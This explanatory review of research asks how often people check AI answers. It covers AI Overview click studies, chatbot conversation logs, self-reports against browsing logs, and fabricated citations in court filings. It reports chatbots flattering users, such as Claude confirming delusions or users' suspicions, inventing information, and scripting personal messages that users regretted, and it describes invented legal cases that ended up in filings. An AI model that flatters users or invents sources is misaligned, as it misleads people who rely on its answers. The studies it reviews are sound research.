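Google places its AI Overviews above a list of ordinary links, so a user who doubts the summary has alternatives on the same screen. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) logged the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The logs included 68,879 different Google searches, about 18 percent of which produced an AI Overview.

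They classified each visit to a results page by what the person did next.

| Next action | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google tends to show overviews for longer queries and for questions, and people might click less on such searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a model that controlled for the length of the query, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click. When an overview appeared, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high, and the odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high for ordinary queries. For questions, which often ended the session even without an overview, the odds of ending it were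 only about 1.2 times as high.

The 1 percent figure depends on some rough measurements. Chapekis and colleagues retrieved the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so the overview they analysed may not be the one the person saw. They matched clicks only to the first three cited sources. They looked only at the next step, so a person who searched again and then opened a source would count as "continuing to search". Leaving the browser for five seconds counted as ending the session. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The study could plausibly have missed some visits to sources, but it would need to have missed a great many for such visits to be common.

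### An experiment that hid the overviews

Pew's comparison can't establish that the overviews caused people to click less, because Google decides which searches get one. To avoid this problem, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomly chose who would see them. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their browser, and had each install a browser extension for two weeks. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

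Agarwal and Sen posted a first version in April and revised it on 17 June 2026. In the revised version, as PPC Land reports, Google produced an overview for about 41 percent of searches. On those searches, overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8 percent, from 0.62 per search among people for whom the extension hid the overview to 0.37 among people who saw it. They also raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54 to 73 percent, a relative increase of 34.5 percent. On searches without an overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

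The drop in clicks came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 87 percent of them. It was clear only for searches for information. Searches meant to reach a particular website or buy something showed no reliable change. People who saw overviews did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more often.

Few of the lost clicks can have been checks on an AI answer, because the people who made the extra clicks had no overview to check. Most were visits to websites to find the answer itself. The overviews displaced this older routine of choosing a source, which gave people some control even when they did not intend to verify anything. In a later article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews received only about 8 percent of all clicks.

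Agarwal and Sen tested one defence of the overviews, that they save people from pointless visits. The groups did not differ in how often people went back to the results page, how often they left a site within ten seconds or how long they stayed, so the visits that the overviews prevented seem to have been about as engaged as the rest.

Satisfaction didn't differ either. After two weeks, both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 overall, and just as highly for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. These ratings count against the idea that overviews greatly improve searching, but like the helpfulness ratings in Pew's health survey, they are weak evidence about accuracy.

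People in the AI Mode group clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 times across all searches in the ordinary Google group. The gap may be larger than this, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. Many people left the AI Mode group or installed other software to get around AI Mode, and those who stayed rated their overall satisfaction more than a point lower than the ordinary Google group did. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because the people who stayed may differ from those who left.

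### Whether chatbots replace searching

A person can also check a chatbot's answer with a search engine, so it matters whether chatbot users search less. Padilla and colleagues followed 2,041 American households that began using chatbots regularly between December 2022 and December 2023, and compared early adopters with households that had yet to start. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that the adopters' searching did not measurably change for about 20 weeks, then fell by 21.7 percent. Searches containing words like "how" or "why" fell sharply, but searches for the name of a particular website did not.

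Nearly all chatbots at that time answered from their training alone and gave no links, so a search engine was the obvious way to check their answers. UCLA Anderson Review interprets the delay as the time people took to learn what chatbots did well, after which they stopped double-checking with a web search. That may be right, but Padilla and colleagues had no record of what people asked the chatbots. A household that searches less may be checking fewer answers, or it may be asking a chatbot the questions it used to ask Google.

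Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Beyond Search*, which followed 4,394 people who adopted chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. These people searched more when they adopted chatbots, then gradually less, though the data for the later weeks are noisy. They also visited more different websites each week, and this increase lasted.

In the later data that Shi and colleagues used, 1,008 households began using ChatGPT regularly. Their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose by about nine a week in the first four weeks. By weeks 20 to 30, searches were about 14 a week lower than expected, a drop equal to 39 percent of the earlier level. Chatbots may prompt searches at first and replace them later, but the pattern could also reflect when people choose to adopt a chatbot. Someone who adopts one when starting a course or a job hunt may use every tool more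 for a month and then less.

In February 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts, a change whose timing users did not choose. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT. They found no overall change in conventional searching. Households that had previously searched relatively little cut back by 3.7 searches a week, or about 36 percent, while those that had searched more showed no clear change.

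Recorded ChatGPT use in the same households rose by only 0.11 sessions a week, so each extra session would have had to replace more than 30 searches to explain the 36 percent fall, which is hard to believe. The panel probably missed much of these people's ChatGPT use, because they had no accounts, and it rarely recorded conversations held without one. Some of the fall may also have had another cause.

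### Why "no click" does not mean "no check"

Most Google searches also end without a visit to an outside website. Shi and colleagues found that 69 percent of Google queries led to no referral, and UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate of up to 68 percent for the first four months of 2026. Someone looking for an opening time, for example, has no reason to visit a website if the results page already shows it.

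People also often use chatbots for tasks that don't involve looking anything up. Gholami and colleagues recorded the browsing of 308 Americans, including the text of their chatbot conversations, and classed about two-thirds of the conversations as requests for information. About a third were requests to write, code or otherwise produce something. If the same split held in the Comscore panel, and every referral came from a request for information, the referral rate for such requests would be about 8 percent, compared with 5.4 percent overall.

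A bigger problem is that many answers have no links. The panel doesn't record whether ChatGPT searched the web in a given session, so the 5.4 percent includes sessions in which the user had no source to open. If half of all sessions had links, and all referrals came from those sessions, the referral rate among them would be about 11 percent. It would match Google's 31.1 percent only if about one session in six had links. The gap between ChatGPT and Google could therefore reflect a shortage of links as well as a reluctance to click. This distinction matters for users' control over sources, because users can choose to ignore a link, but without one they have to find a source themselves.

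People can also reach sources through a search engine. Shi and colleagues found that 79 percent of ChatGPT sessions had search-engine activity within 30 minutes before or after. Some of these searches must have been checks, for instance when a person pastes a doubtful claim into Google. But the figure also includes searches made before the conversation and searches about something else, and many people use Google throughout the day. The other 21 percent of sessions are more informative, because the user almost certainly didn't check the answer with a search engine on that computer around that time.

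Gholami and colleagues report that people visited an outside website within five minutes of messaging a chatbot 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than after a search query. This counts any website, reached in any way and for any reason, so it includes a person who has ChatGPT reword an email and then returns to a shopping site. The 70 percent figure is therefore far too high as an estimate of how often people check a chatbot's answers, and 5.4 percent is probably too low.

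Gholami and colleagues looked at browsing sessions that included both a search engine and a chatbot, focusing on the moment when a person switched from one to the other and did not go back. In 60 percent of cases the person moved from the search engine to the chatbot, and in 40 percent the other way. Only a switch from the chatbot to the search engine could be a final check on a chatbot's answer, and some of the people who made that switch were probably just moving on to another task.

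Some checks leave no trace in a desktop panel. The woman with the sore back might ask ChatGPT on her laptop, then open the health service's page on her phone or ring the pharmacist. She might hover over the links to see which organisations they belong to, as many of CNTI's interviewees did, without loading a page. If she opens the manufacturer's leaflet as a PDF, Shi and colleagues' rules exclude it, because they cover web pages but not document downloads.

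People also click links for reasons other than checking a claim, such as to buy things, use a calculator or read more about a subject they already believe they understand. About a quarter of the ChatGPT referrals whose landing page Shi and colleagues could classify led to a website's homepage, which seldom contains the evidence for a particular claim.

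## What conversation records show about users questioning answers

About one in five messages that people send to ChatGPT from personal accounts asks for information, about the same share as ask for help with writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent of requests, while coding help accounts for 4.6 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Both articles use OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The sample excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

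An earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), gave a higher figure for information-seeking. It sorted conversations by topic with automated tools, and the share seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Southern notes that the newer data show a smaller rise. OpenAI may have changed how it classifies messages, so the difference between the two figures is poor evidence that information-seeking has declined since 2025.

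The topic labels also separate questions that a user would consider the same kind. A general question about ibuprofen might count as seeking information, while the same question from someone who describes her ulcer might count as practical guidance. Sorting messages by purpose avoids this problem. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classified 49 percent of messages in 2025 as "asking", 40 percent as "doing", such as drafting or programming, and 11 percent as "expressing". OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that asking was still the largest category outside work, while doing dominated at work.

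Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a separate set of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by an opt-in panel of Americans. Health was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. Its share peaked at about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning, when few people can call a doctor.

### Accepting, checking and challenging

Conversation records can show whether someone questioned an answer in the chat itself. Biswas and Lin used records from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to take part. They paired each answer with the user's next message, producing 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations. A language model then sorted the users' replies into four classes. The examples below are invented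 replies to a chatbot that has just called ibuprofen "usually fine" with sertraline.

| Class | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Continues without a visible check or challenge | "How many can I take a day?" |
| Checking | Asks for evidence, grounds or confirmation without offering a different answer | "What is that based on?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer, or proposes a correction or alternative | "My leaflet says to ask a doctor first." |
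| Not qualifying | Doesn't engage with a claim that could be checked | "Now help me write an email." |

About three-quarters of the replies (368,644) fell into one of the first three classes. In 28.7 percent of these, users questioned the answer by checking or challenging it. The rate was 30.3 percent in ShareChat and 25.2 percent in WildChat.

Users questioned the answer in 28.7 percent of the qualifying replies and about 22 percent of all replies. Neither figure is the share of all answers that people question, because the pairs leave out every answer to which the user didn't reply. Someone who asks one question, reads the answer and leaves isn't in the data at all. In longer conversations, the last answer is usually missing for the same reason, although it may be the one that the user acts on.

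Challenges seem to be more common than checks. After a reply that accepted an answer, 10.1 percent of the next replies were challenges and 8.2 percent were checks. A user can challenge an answer because she has looked it up elsewhere, already believes something different, or would prefer another suggestion. A check helps more when the model responds well to it.

One human coder labelled 650 of the replies without seeing the language model's labels. The coder agreed with 89 percent of the model's checking labels, 92 percent of its challenging labels and 81 percent of its accepting labels. Because there was no second coder, we don't know whether two people would label the replies the same way. Biswas and Lin also have no estimate of how many checks the model missed. If many of the replies it wrongly labelled as accepting were questions, the true rate is higher than 28.7 percent.

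The way conversations were selected could raise or lower the measured rate of questioning. People may share a conversation because the chatbot made an amusing mistake or because it did something impressive, and those who let researchers record their conversations may be unusually careful about what they type. The rate also differed between models. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1 percent of qualifying answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8 percent from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced both.

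### Authority without a link

Phrases invoking research, reports, experts or another outside authority appeared in 31.9 percent of the qualifying answers, but only 1.33 percent of the answers contained an explicit web address.

Both numbers are rough. Biswas and Lin found the phrases by matching word patterns, and when the coder reviewed about 20 matches, only two-thirds invoked an authority. Applying that rate to the whole sample would reduce the 31.9 percent to about 21 percent and the ratio to about 16 to 1. The 1.33 percent probably understates how many links users saw, because saved conversations can lose them. Perplexity is built around web search, yet only 0.5 percent of its answers in the data contained a web address. Many of the ChatGPT conversations also date from before most users could search the web with it.

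In the saved text, answers that appealed to authority with phrases like "studies suggest" were barely more likely than others to include a link. The correlation between the two was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always occur together.

Users were more likely both to check and to challenge answers that contained links, in a model that controlled for topic, platform, answer length and position in the conversation. The links may have prompted this by giving users something to compare with the answer. Or these users may have already been arguing with the chatbot and asked it for a source.

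### Uncertainty and the user's next message

Words that express uncertainty, such as "may be", made little difference to what users did next. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10 percent higher after answers with such words than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4 percent higher.

The effect depended on the task. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, uncertain wording was associated with 8 percent more checking relative to accepting, but 14 percent less challenging. Perhaps users who read that a fault "may be" in a cable ask how to tell, while users who have already replaced the cable object when they read that the fault is there.

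Users questioned answers somewhat more when they were directly advised to check them, with both ratios a little under a quarter higher. The association with refusals was stronger: when people were looking for information, the ratio of challenging to accepting was almost three times as high after a refusal. Many of these users were probably objecting that the chatbot hadn't helped them, rather than doubting a fact.

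Biswas and Lin also tested how well the features of an answer predicted the class of the user's reply. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.55. The topic, the purpose of the conversation and how far it had progressed scored 0.59. Adding the model, the length of the answer and everything else they had recorded raised the score only to 0.62. These variables therefore miss most of what makes a person question an answer, which may include what the person already knows, how much the answer matters and whether it is wrong.

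### A minority of conversations with many questions

In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned about 71 percent of answers or more. This group included 14.0 percent of the conversations that opened with technical help, 12.4 percent of those that opened with a search for information, and 5.2 percent of those that opened with writing.

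A user who had just questioned an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one than a user who had just accepted an answer. Most of this gap disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation. They then estimated that questioning one answer made a user anywhere from about 3 points less likely to 8 points more likely to question the next, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. Some conversations contain a lot of questioning throughout, and questioning one answer doesn't seem to do much to start a habit of it.

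The users in those conversations may have been sceptical, or the chatbots may have kept getting things wrong. Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were correct, so they can't tell these explanations apart. For the same reason, their data can't show overreliance or calibrated reliance.

When a suggested fix for a technical problem fails, the user has evidence that the answer was wrong and a reason to object. Users with other kinds of questions often have no such evidence. The woman who asks about sertraline and ibuprofen gets none unless she starts to bleed. Someone who asks for a letter has even less to go on, because it can read well whether or not its claims are true.

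### Refining a draft without questioning it

Anthropic (2026) studied this difference in its *AI Fluency Index*. It used language models to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. In 85.7 percent of them, users refined their work over several messages instead of accepting the first response.

The high rate of refining partly reflects Anthropic's sample, which included only conversations with several exchanges. People who keep writing to a chatbot are likely to be refining something. Anthropic also found that users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Longer conversations may explain some of this, because each extra message is another chance to do either. Anthropic doesn't claim that refining makes people evaluate answers more.

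About one conversation in eight produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or a small app. In these conversations, users gave more instructions but evaluated less.

| Behaviour | Difference when there was an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Providing examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work | +9.7 |
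| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

Users visibly checked facts in about four fewer of every 100 conversations when there was an artifact. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished. But it compared conversations with and without artifacts, not more and less polished versions of the same work. The tasks themselves may explain the gap, since a page layout contains few facts to check. Users may also have tested the work outside the chat, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

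Despite these limits, the result fits Biswas and Lin's finding that conversations about writing are seldom among the most sceptical. In both sets of records, people who want a piece of text seem to spend their effort on directing it. Suppose the woman asks a chatbot to turn its advice on painkillers into a message for her sister. She then asks it to shorten the message, make it warmer and remove the word "gastrointestinal". The index would count these requests as refining, and they give her control over the wording. But she still hasn't asked where "usually fine" came from, and the advice may not apply to her sister, who takes a different antidepressant.

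Users told Claude how they wanted it to work with them in only 30 percent of conversations. Such instructions, for instance to push back on their assumptions or to explain what it was unsure about, might encourage questions.

### When users hand over judgments

Some people ask a chatbot to decide what they should believe, value or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not truly her own, or acts against her values. Because a conversation seldom reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each outcome.

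They first used a small Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* gives the rates of severe potential as simple fractions.

| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
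| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. They include Claude failing to correct a mistaken statistic and a user asking whether to send a message now, which many people would consider an ordinary request for advice.

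Subject matter made a large difference. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone asking whether to leave her husband.

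The severe rates are imprecise. When Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with human ones on a four-level scale, more than 95 percent were within one level. By that measure, a "severe" rating matches a human's "moderate". The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe ratings.

When users formed distorted beliefs, it was often because Claude agreed with what they already suspected, or was too precise about something it couldn't know, such as what another person was thinking. Users typically asked for this agreement and then built on it. Invented information was rarely the cause. Users could catch an invented court case by checking a source, but they have no source to check for whether a colleague secretly resents them.

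### Why potential is not the same as harm

Sharma and colleagues use a comparison with doctors to explain why their ratings don't measure harm. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but whether this leads to harm depends on how well she serves the patient's interests. Similarly, a man who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship may have made the decision weeks ago and want help only with the words.

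The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. Of 1.5 million conversations, about 720 (0.048 percent) showed signs of distorted beliefs and about 270 (0.018 percent) showed signs of distorted actions. None showed signs of distorted value judgments. These figures are probably too low, because the signs had to appear in the same conversation, and a person who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

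Users' ratings are a poor guide to such harm. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential for it. The Decoder reports that approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted value judgments or done things they regretted. It stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them, which would make sense if they didn't know they were wrong. Moderate or severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

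### Words sent in the user's name

Handing over actions was the rarest of the three problems at the severe level, but it looks more common when moderate cases are included. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 13,172 moderate or severe conversations of this kind in detail, compared with 7,883 for value judgments and 7,200 for beliefs. The most common form was a complete script, usually for a personal relationship. In some conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, accepted the wording with little or no change, and came back for the next line after 50 or 100 exchanges. Claude told some of them how many hours to wait before replying.

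Some users who sent such messages immediately regretted it, writing that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. This could happen even if nothing in the messages was false. The users had given up the last of the four editorial decisions, what to use or pass on, and then found that the words didn't represent them.

This kind of control needs a different check from the one that guards against false beliefs. The woman or anyone else can look up whether her sister's antidepressant raises the risk of bleeding with ibuprofen, but only she can judge whether a message to her sister says what she means. She can judge that by reading it slowly before she sends it, which takes less effort than opening a source but leaves no trace in the conversation. A record that ends with "perfect, I'll send this" looks the same whether she pasted the message unchanged or rewrote half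 of it on her phone.

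## Comparing reported with observed checking

Roughly four in ten people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source. Browsing records show that people visit an outside website in about one in twenty ChatGPT sessions. People almost certainly overstate how often they click, but by less than these figures suggest, because the two figures measure different things.

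### How large the gap is

The survey figure is 44 percent, based on the Reuters Institute's data for 27 markets. The published numbers are rounded, so the exact figure could be anywhere from 37 to 53 percent.

That figure is a share of people, while the 5.4 percent that Shi and colleagues recorded is a share of sessions. To compare them, suppose that people who say "always" or "often" click in half of their sessions, that nobody else ever clicks, and that both groups use chatbots equally often. Clicks would then occur in 22 percent of sessions (18 to 26 percent allowing for rounding), about four times the recorded rate. Both figures could be accurate if "often" meant about one session in eight, but few people would use the word that way.

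The two sources also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Survey | Browsing records |
|---|---|---|
| People | Users of chatbots for news | Households that use ChatGPT |
| Subject | News | Anything, including writing and coding |
| Unit | A person's usual habit | A single session |
| Place | 27 markets | United States |
| Period | 2026 | October 2024 to July 2025 |
| Device | Any | Desktop computers |

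Several of these differences probably make the gap look larger than it is. A chatbot usually has to search the web to answer a question about the news, so its answer usually comes with links, whereas many of the recorded sessions had none. If only half of the sessions had links, the gap would be about twofold instead of fourfold. The records also exclude clicks on phones, and they begin when OpenAI had just started offering web search.

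Answers also differ by country, in ways that are harder to predict. In the UK, 1 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots, compared with 8 percent in South Korea. So the average for 27 markets may be a poor guide to what Americans would say.

The American survey by Warren and colleagues is a closer match in place, period and subject. About 4 percent of its respondents said they never verify an answer, while about three-quarters of the households in the browsing records never visited a website from ChatGPT. The gap is large, but the definitions also differ greatly, since the survey counted talking to a friend as verifying.

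The direction of the gap between reported and observed checking is much more certain than its size. For clicks on links, a twofold to fourfold difference is a reasonable guess, but that estimate depends heavily on what people mean by "often" and how many answers had links.

### Reports and logs from the same people

A study that collects reports and logs from the same people avoids most of these problems. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One was whether the American drug regulator has approved spironolactone for acne. Each question came with a prewritten chatbot answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or use a Google search panel on the same page.

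After each question, participants ticked what they had based their final answer on, and software logged what they clicked. The study mainly tested ways of displaying a chatbot's uncertainty, so the cleanest comparison comes from the 48 people who saw no such display.

| | Reported, chatbot right | Reported, chatbot wrong | Logged, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used links in the answer | 53.6% | 48.1% | 55.7% |
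| Searched the internet | 48.3% | 57.0% | 34.2% |

People's reports of using links roughly matched the log. They said they had used links on about 51 percent of questions and, according to the log, opened them on about 56 percent. The small gap could be because people opened a page, found nothing useful and based their answer on something else.

The reported rate of searching was about 53 percent, while the logged rate was 34 percent. Some participants may have exaggerated. The log also seems to cover only the search panel built into the study, so it would have missed a search that a participant made on Google in another tab and truthfully reported.

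These group averages could agree even if many individual reports were wrong. Still, they suggest people can report their checks fairly well when a researcher asks about a particular action right afterwards. General surveys instead ask about a vague habit over months.

The result is a poor guide to how often people check in everyday life, because participants were paid to work on hard medical questions and had links and a search box in front of them. Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge that placing these tools so prominently may have encouraged people to use them.

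An honest report of checking also doesn't show that the check worked. One participant described carefully verifying answers through web searches and felt very confident, but got only half the questions right, no better than guessing.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had people install a browser extension that recorded the address of each page they visited during a six-question task, instead of relying on their reports. The final sample was 199 people. Earlier experiments had asked people whether they consulted another source, but Yazan and colleagues considered the answers too noisy. They also worried that asking after every question would tire participants, and that some would not disclose what they had used.

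Participants followed the chatbot's links to only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages they visited. They reached the rest in other ways, often through a web-search button that Yazan and colleagues had placed beside the chatbot. A researcher who counted only clicks on the chatbot's links would have missed almost all of this checking. Real chatbots don't usually have a button that opens a Google search for the user's question, so the 1 percent figure probably doesn't apply to everyday use. But it shows that people who ignore a chatbot's citations may be checking its answers elsewhere.

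Another user study found much less interest in citations than Villavicencio and colleagues did. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that participants hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22 percent of the time and clicked them about 12 percent of the time, the highest rates for any chatbot in the comparison. Participants were highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. Someone who hovers over a reference to see where it leads might reasonably say in a survey that she reviews the sources, but her browsing records would contain no visit.

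### What research on screen time adds

Researchers have compared reports with logs for much longer in studies of phones and social media. Parry and colleagues pooled many such comparisons in a 2021 meta-analysis. Fewer than 10 percent of screen time estimates fell within 5 percent of the logged time, according to a summary in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* adds that similar shares of studies found under-reporting and over-reporting.

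People are poor at estimating their own use of technology, but they don't always overestimate or always underestimate it. When they misreport checking, they are more likely to overstate it, because most people know they are supposed to check. Screen time is a less clear test of this tendency to give the approved answer, since people may misreport it because a high number embarrasses them or because they don't know the figure.

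How accurately people report their behavior also depends on the period they have to remember. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' reports of their social media use with logs from tracking software on their phones. The software recorded an average of 1.64 hours a day. The adolescents reported 1.44 hours when they described the past year and 1.63 hours when they answered just after the tracking period.

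Sometimes self-reports and logs differ partly because the log is incomplete. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study in which 49 students said they spent an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software recorded 26 minutes. The students probably did overestimate, but the software ran only on their computers and missed their phone use. The desktop records of ChatGPT use also leave out use on phones.

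Errors in self-reports can also create misleading patterns. Studies that ask people about their screen time often find that heavier users have lower well-being, whereas studies that use logs typically find little or no relationship. Similar caution applies to survey findings about which groups check chatbot answers most, because a group that seems to check more may only describe itself more favourably or have a broader idea of what counts as checking.

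### Why reports and records differ

Differences in what people mean by "checking" probably explain much of the gap. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) found that between 93 and 100 percent of students who used language models for an assignment said they verified the output. But the methods they could tick included "manual reasoning" (thinking the answer through) as well as testing and web search. Web search use was highest in a course on human-computer interaction, at 56 percent, so a question about web searches alone would have produced a much lower rate of checking.

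Thinking an answer through can be a good check for a programmer who understands the code. It is much weaker for the woman who takes sertraline, because she can't work out the risk of bleeding by reasoning alone. Browsing records don't show this kind of checking, or questions put to the chatbot itself, which are the checks Biswas and Lin counted.

People also seem to attach unspoken conditions to "always" and "often". Several people told Ryser and colleagues that they consistently verify answers, particularly in academic or professional work. Warren and colleagues' respondents leaned towards agreeing that they often double-check, but were almost evenly balanced on "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false". Someone who often checks answers, but only those that look wrong, could sincerely agree with both statements.

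Poor recall could add to the gap. People may remember opening three pages to settle a doubt more easily than accepting an answer and moving on. If they estimate their habits from the occasions they remember, they would overestimate how often they check. This is plausible, but none of the chatbot studies tests it directly. At least some claims of "always" checking can't be literally true. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88 percent of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, and nobody checks that much.

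Some people intend to check, then find that it takes too long. The interviewee who told Warren and colleagues that she skips sources when in a rush called checking them "extra work". Another wanted to know how confident a chatbot was so that he could decide "how much research I should put in myself". If people answer a survey by describing what they do when they have time, they will sincerely overstate how often they check. The much higher rate of link clicks in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, because checking took little effort there. The participants also had fewer distractions and a clearer reason to get the answer right.

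It is harder to show that people give flattering answers on purpose. The Reuters Institute warns that they might, and the wording of some questions may encourage it. Asking how often someone takes various steps "to verify the accuracy of a response" implies that a sensible person would take some of them. Ryser and colleagues found that 11 percent of people said they do not verify at all, but only 3 percent explained why. Those who gave no reason may have been embarrassed, or may not have wanted to type one. The close match between reported and logged use of links is evidence against widespread exaggeration, though people may answer more honestly when they suspect that software is recording their clicks.

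Researchers could separate these explanations by logging people's browsing on all their devices for a few weeks and asking them about particular conversations the same day. Comparing the same-day answers with a general survey at the end would show how much comes from memory and how much from definitions.

### People with a duty to check

Lawyers know how to look up a case, and they have stronger reasons to check than ordinary users because they are responsible for what they file and a judge or an opponent may read every citation. Some still don't check. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers cited invented decisions. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

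Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations since 2025. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

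Most of these cases involve people who represented themselves, often because they could not get a lawyer. They too are responsible for what they tell a court, but many lack the training to recognise an invented case. The database therefore mainly records ordinary people relying on chatbots in a setting where someone else eventually checked.

Trained professionals still appear regularly in cases of suspected AI errors. According to a November 2026 Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case before the High Court, and the reference apparently came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The prosecutor may not have set out to use a chatbot, since an ordinary search can now begin with an AI answer. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &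 Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by the end of October.

The problem extends beyond the courts. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five occasions when AI errors embarrassed governments after generated text or citations ended up in official or semi-official documents. Official documents often pass through several people before publication, and each may assume that someone else has checked the references.

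These examples prove that skill, a formal duty and the threat of punishment do not guarantee even an easy check. Finding out whether a court decision exists takes a minute or two in a free database. But the examples can't show how often professionals fail to check, because a case must pass through several stages before anyone counts it. The expected number of cases in the database is roughly

*N* = *F* × *a* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *d*,

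where *F* is the number of court filings, *a* the share written with AI, *e* the share of those drafts that contain invented material, *c* the share of flawed drafts that someone corrects before filing, and *d* the share of the remaining errors that reach the database. Only *c* measures checking, and nobody has good figures for the other terms.

*d* is certainly below 1. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits errors that no judge noticed and errors that the court corrected without mentioning them in a decision. A nonexistent case is also much easier to notice than a chatbot's misdescription of a real one, so the database probably contains few of these subtler errors.

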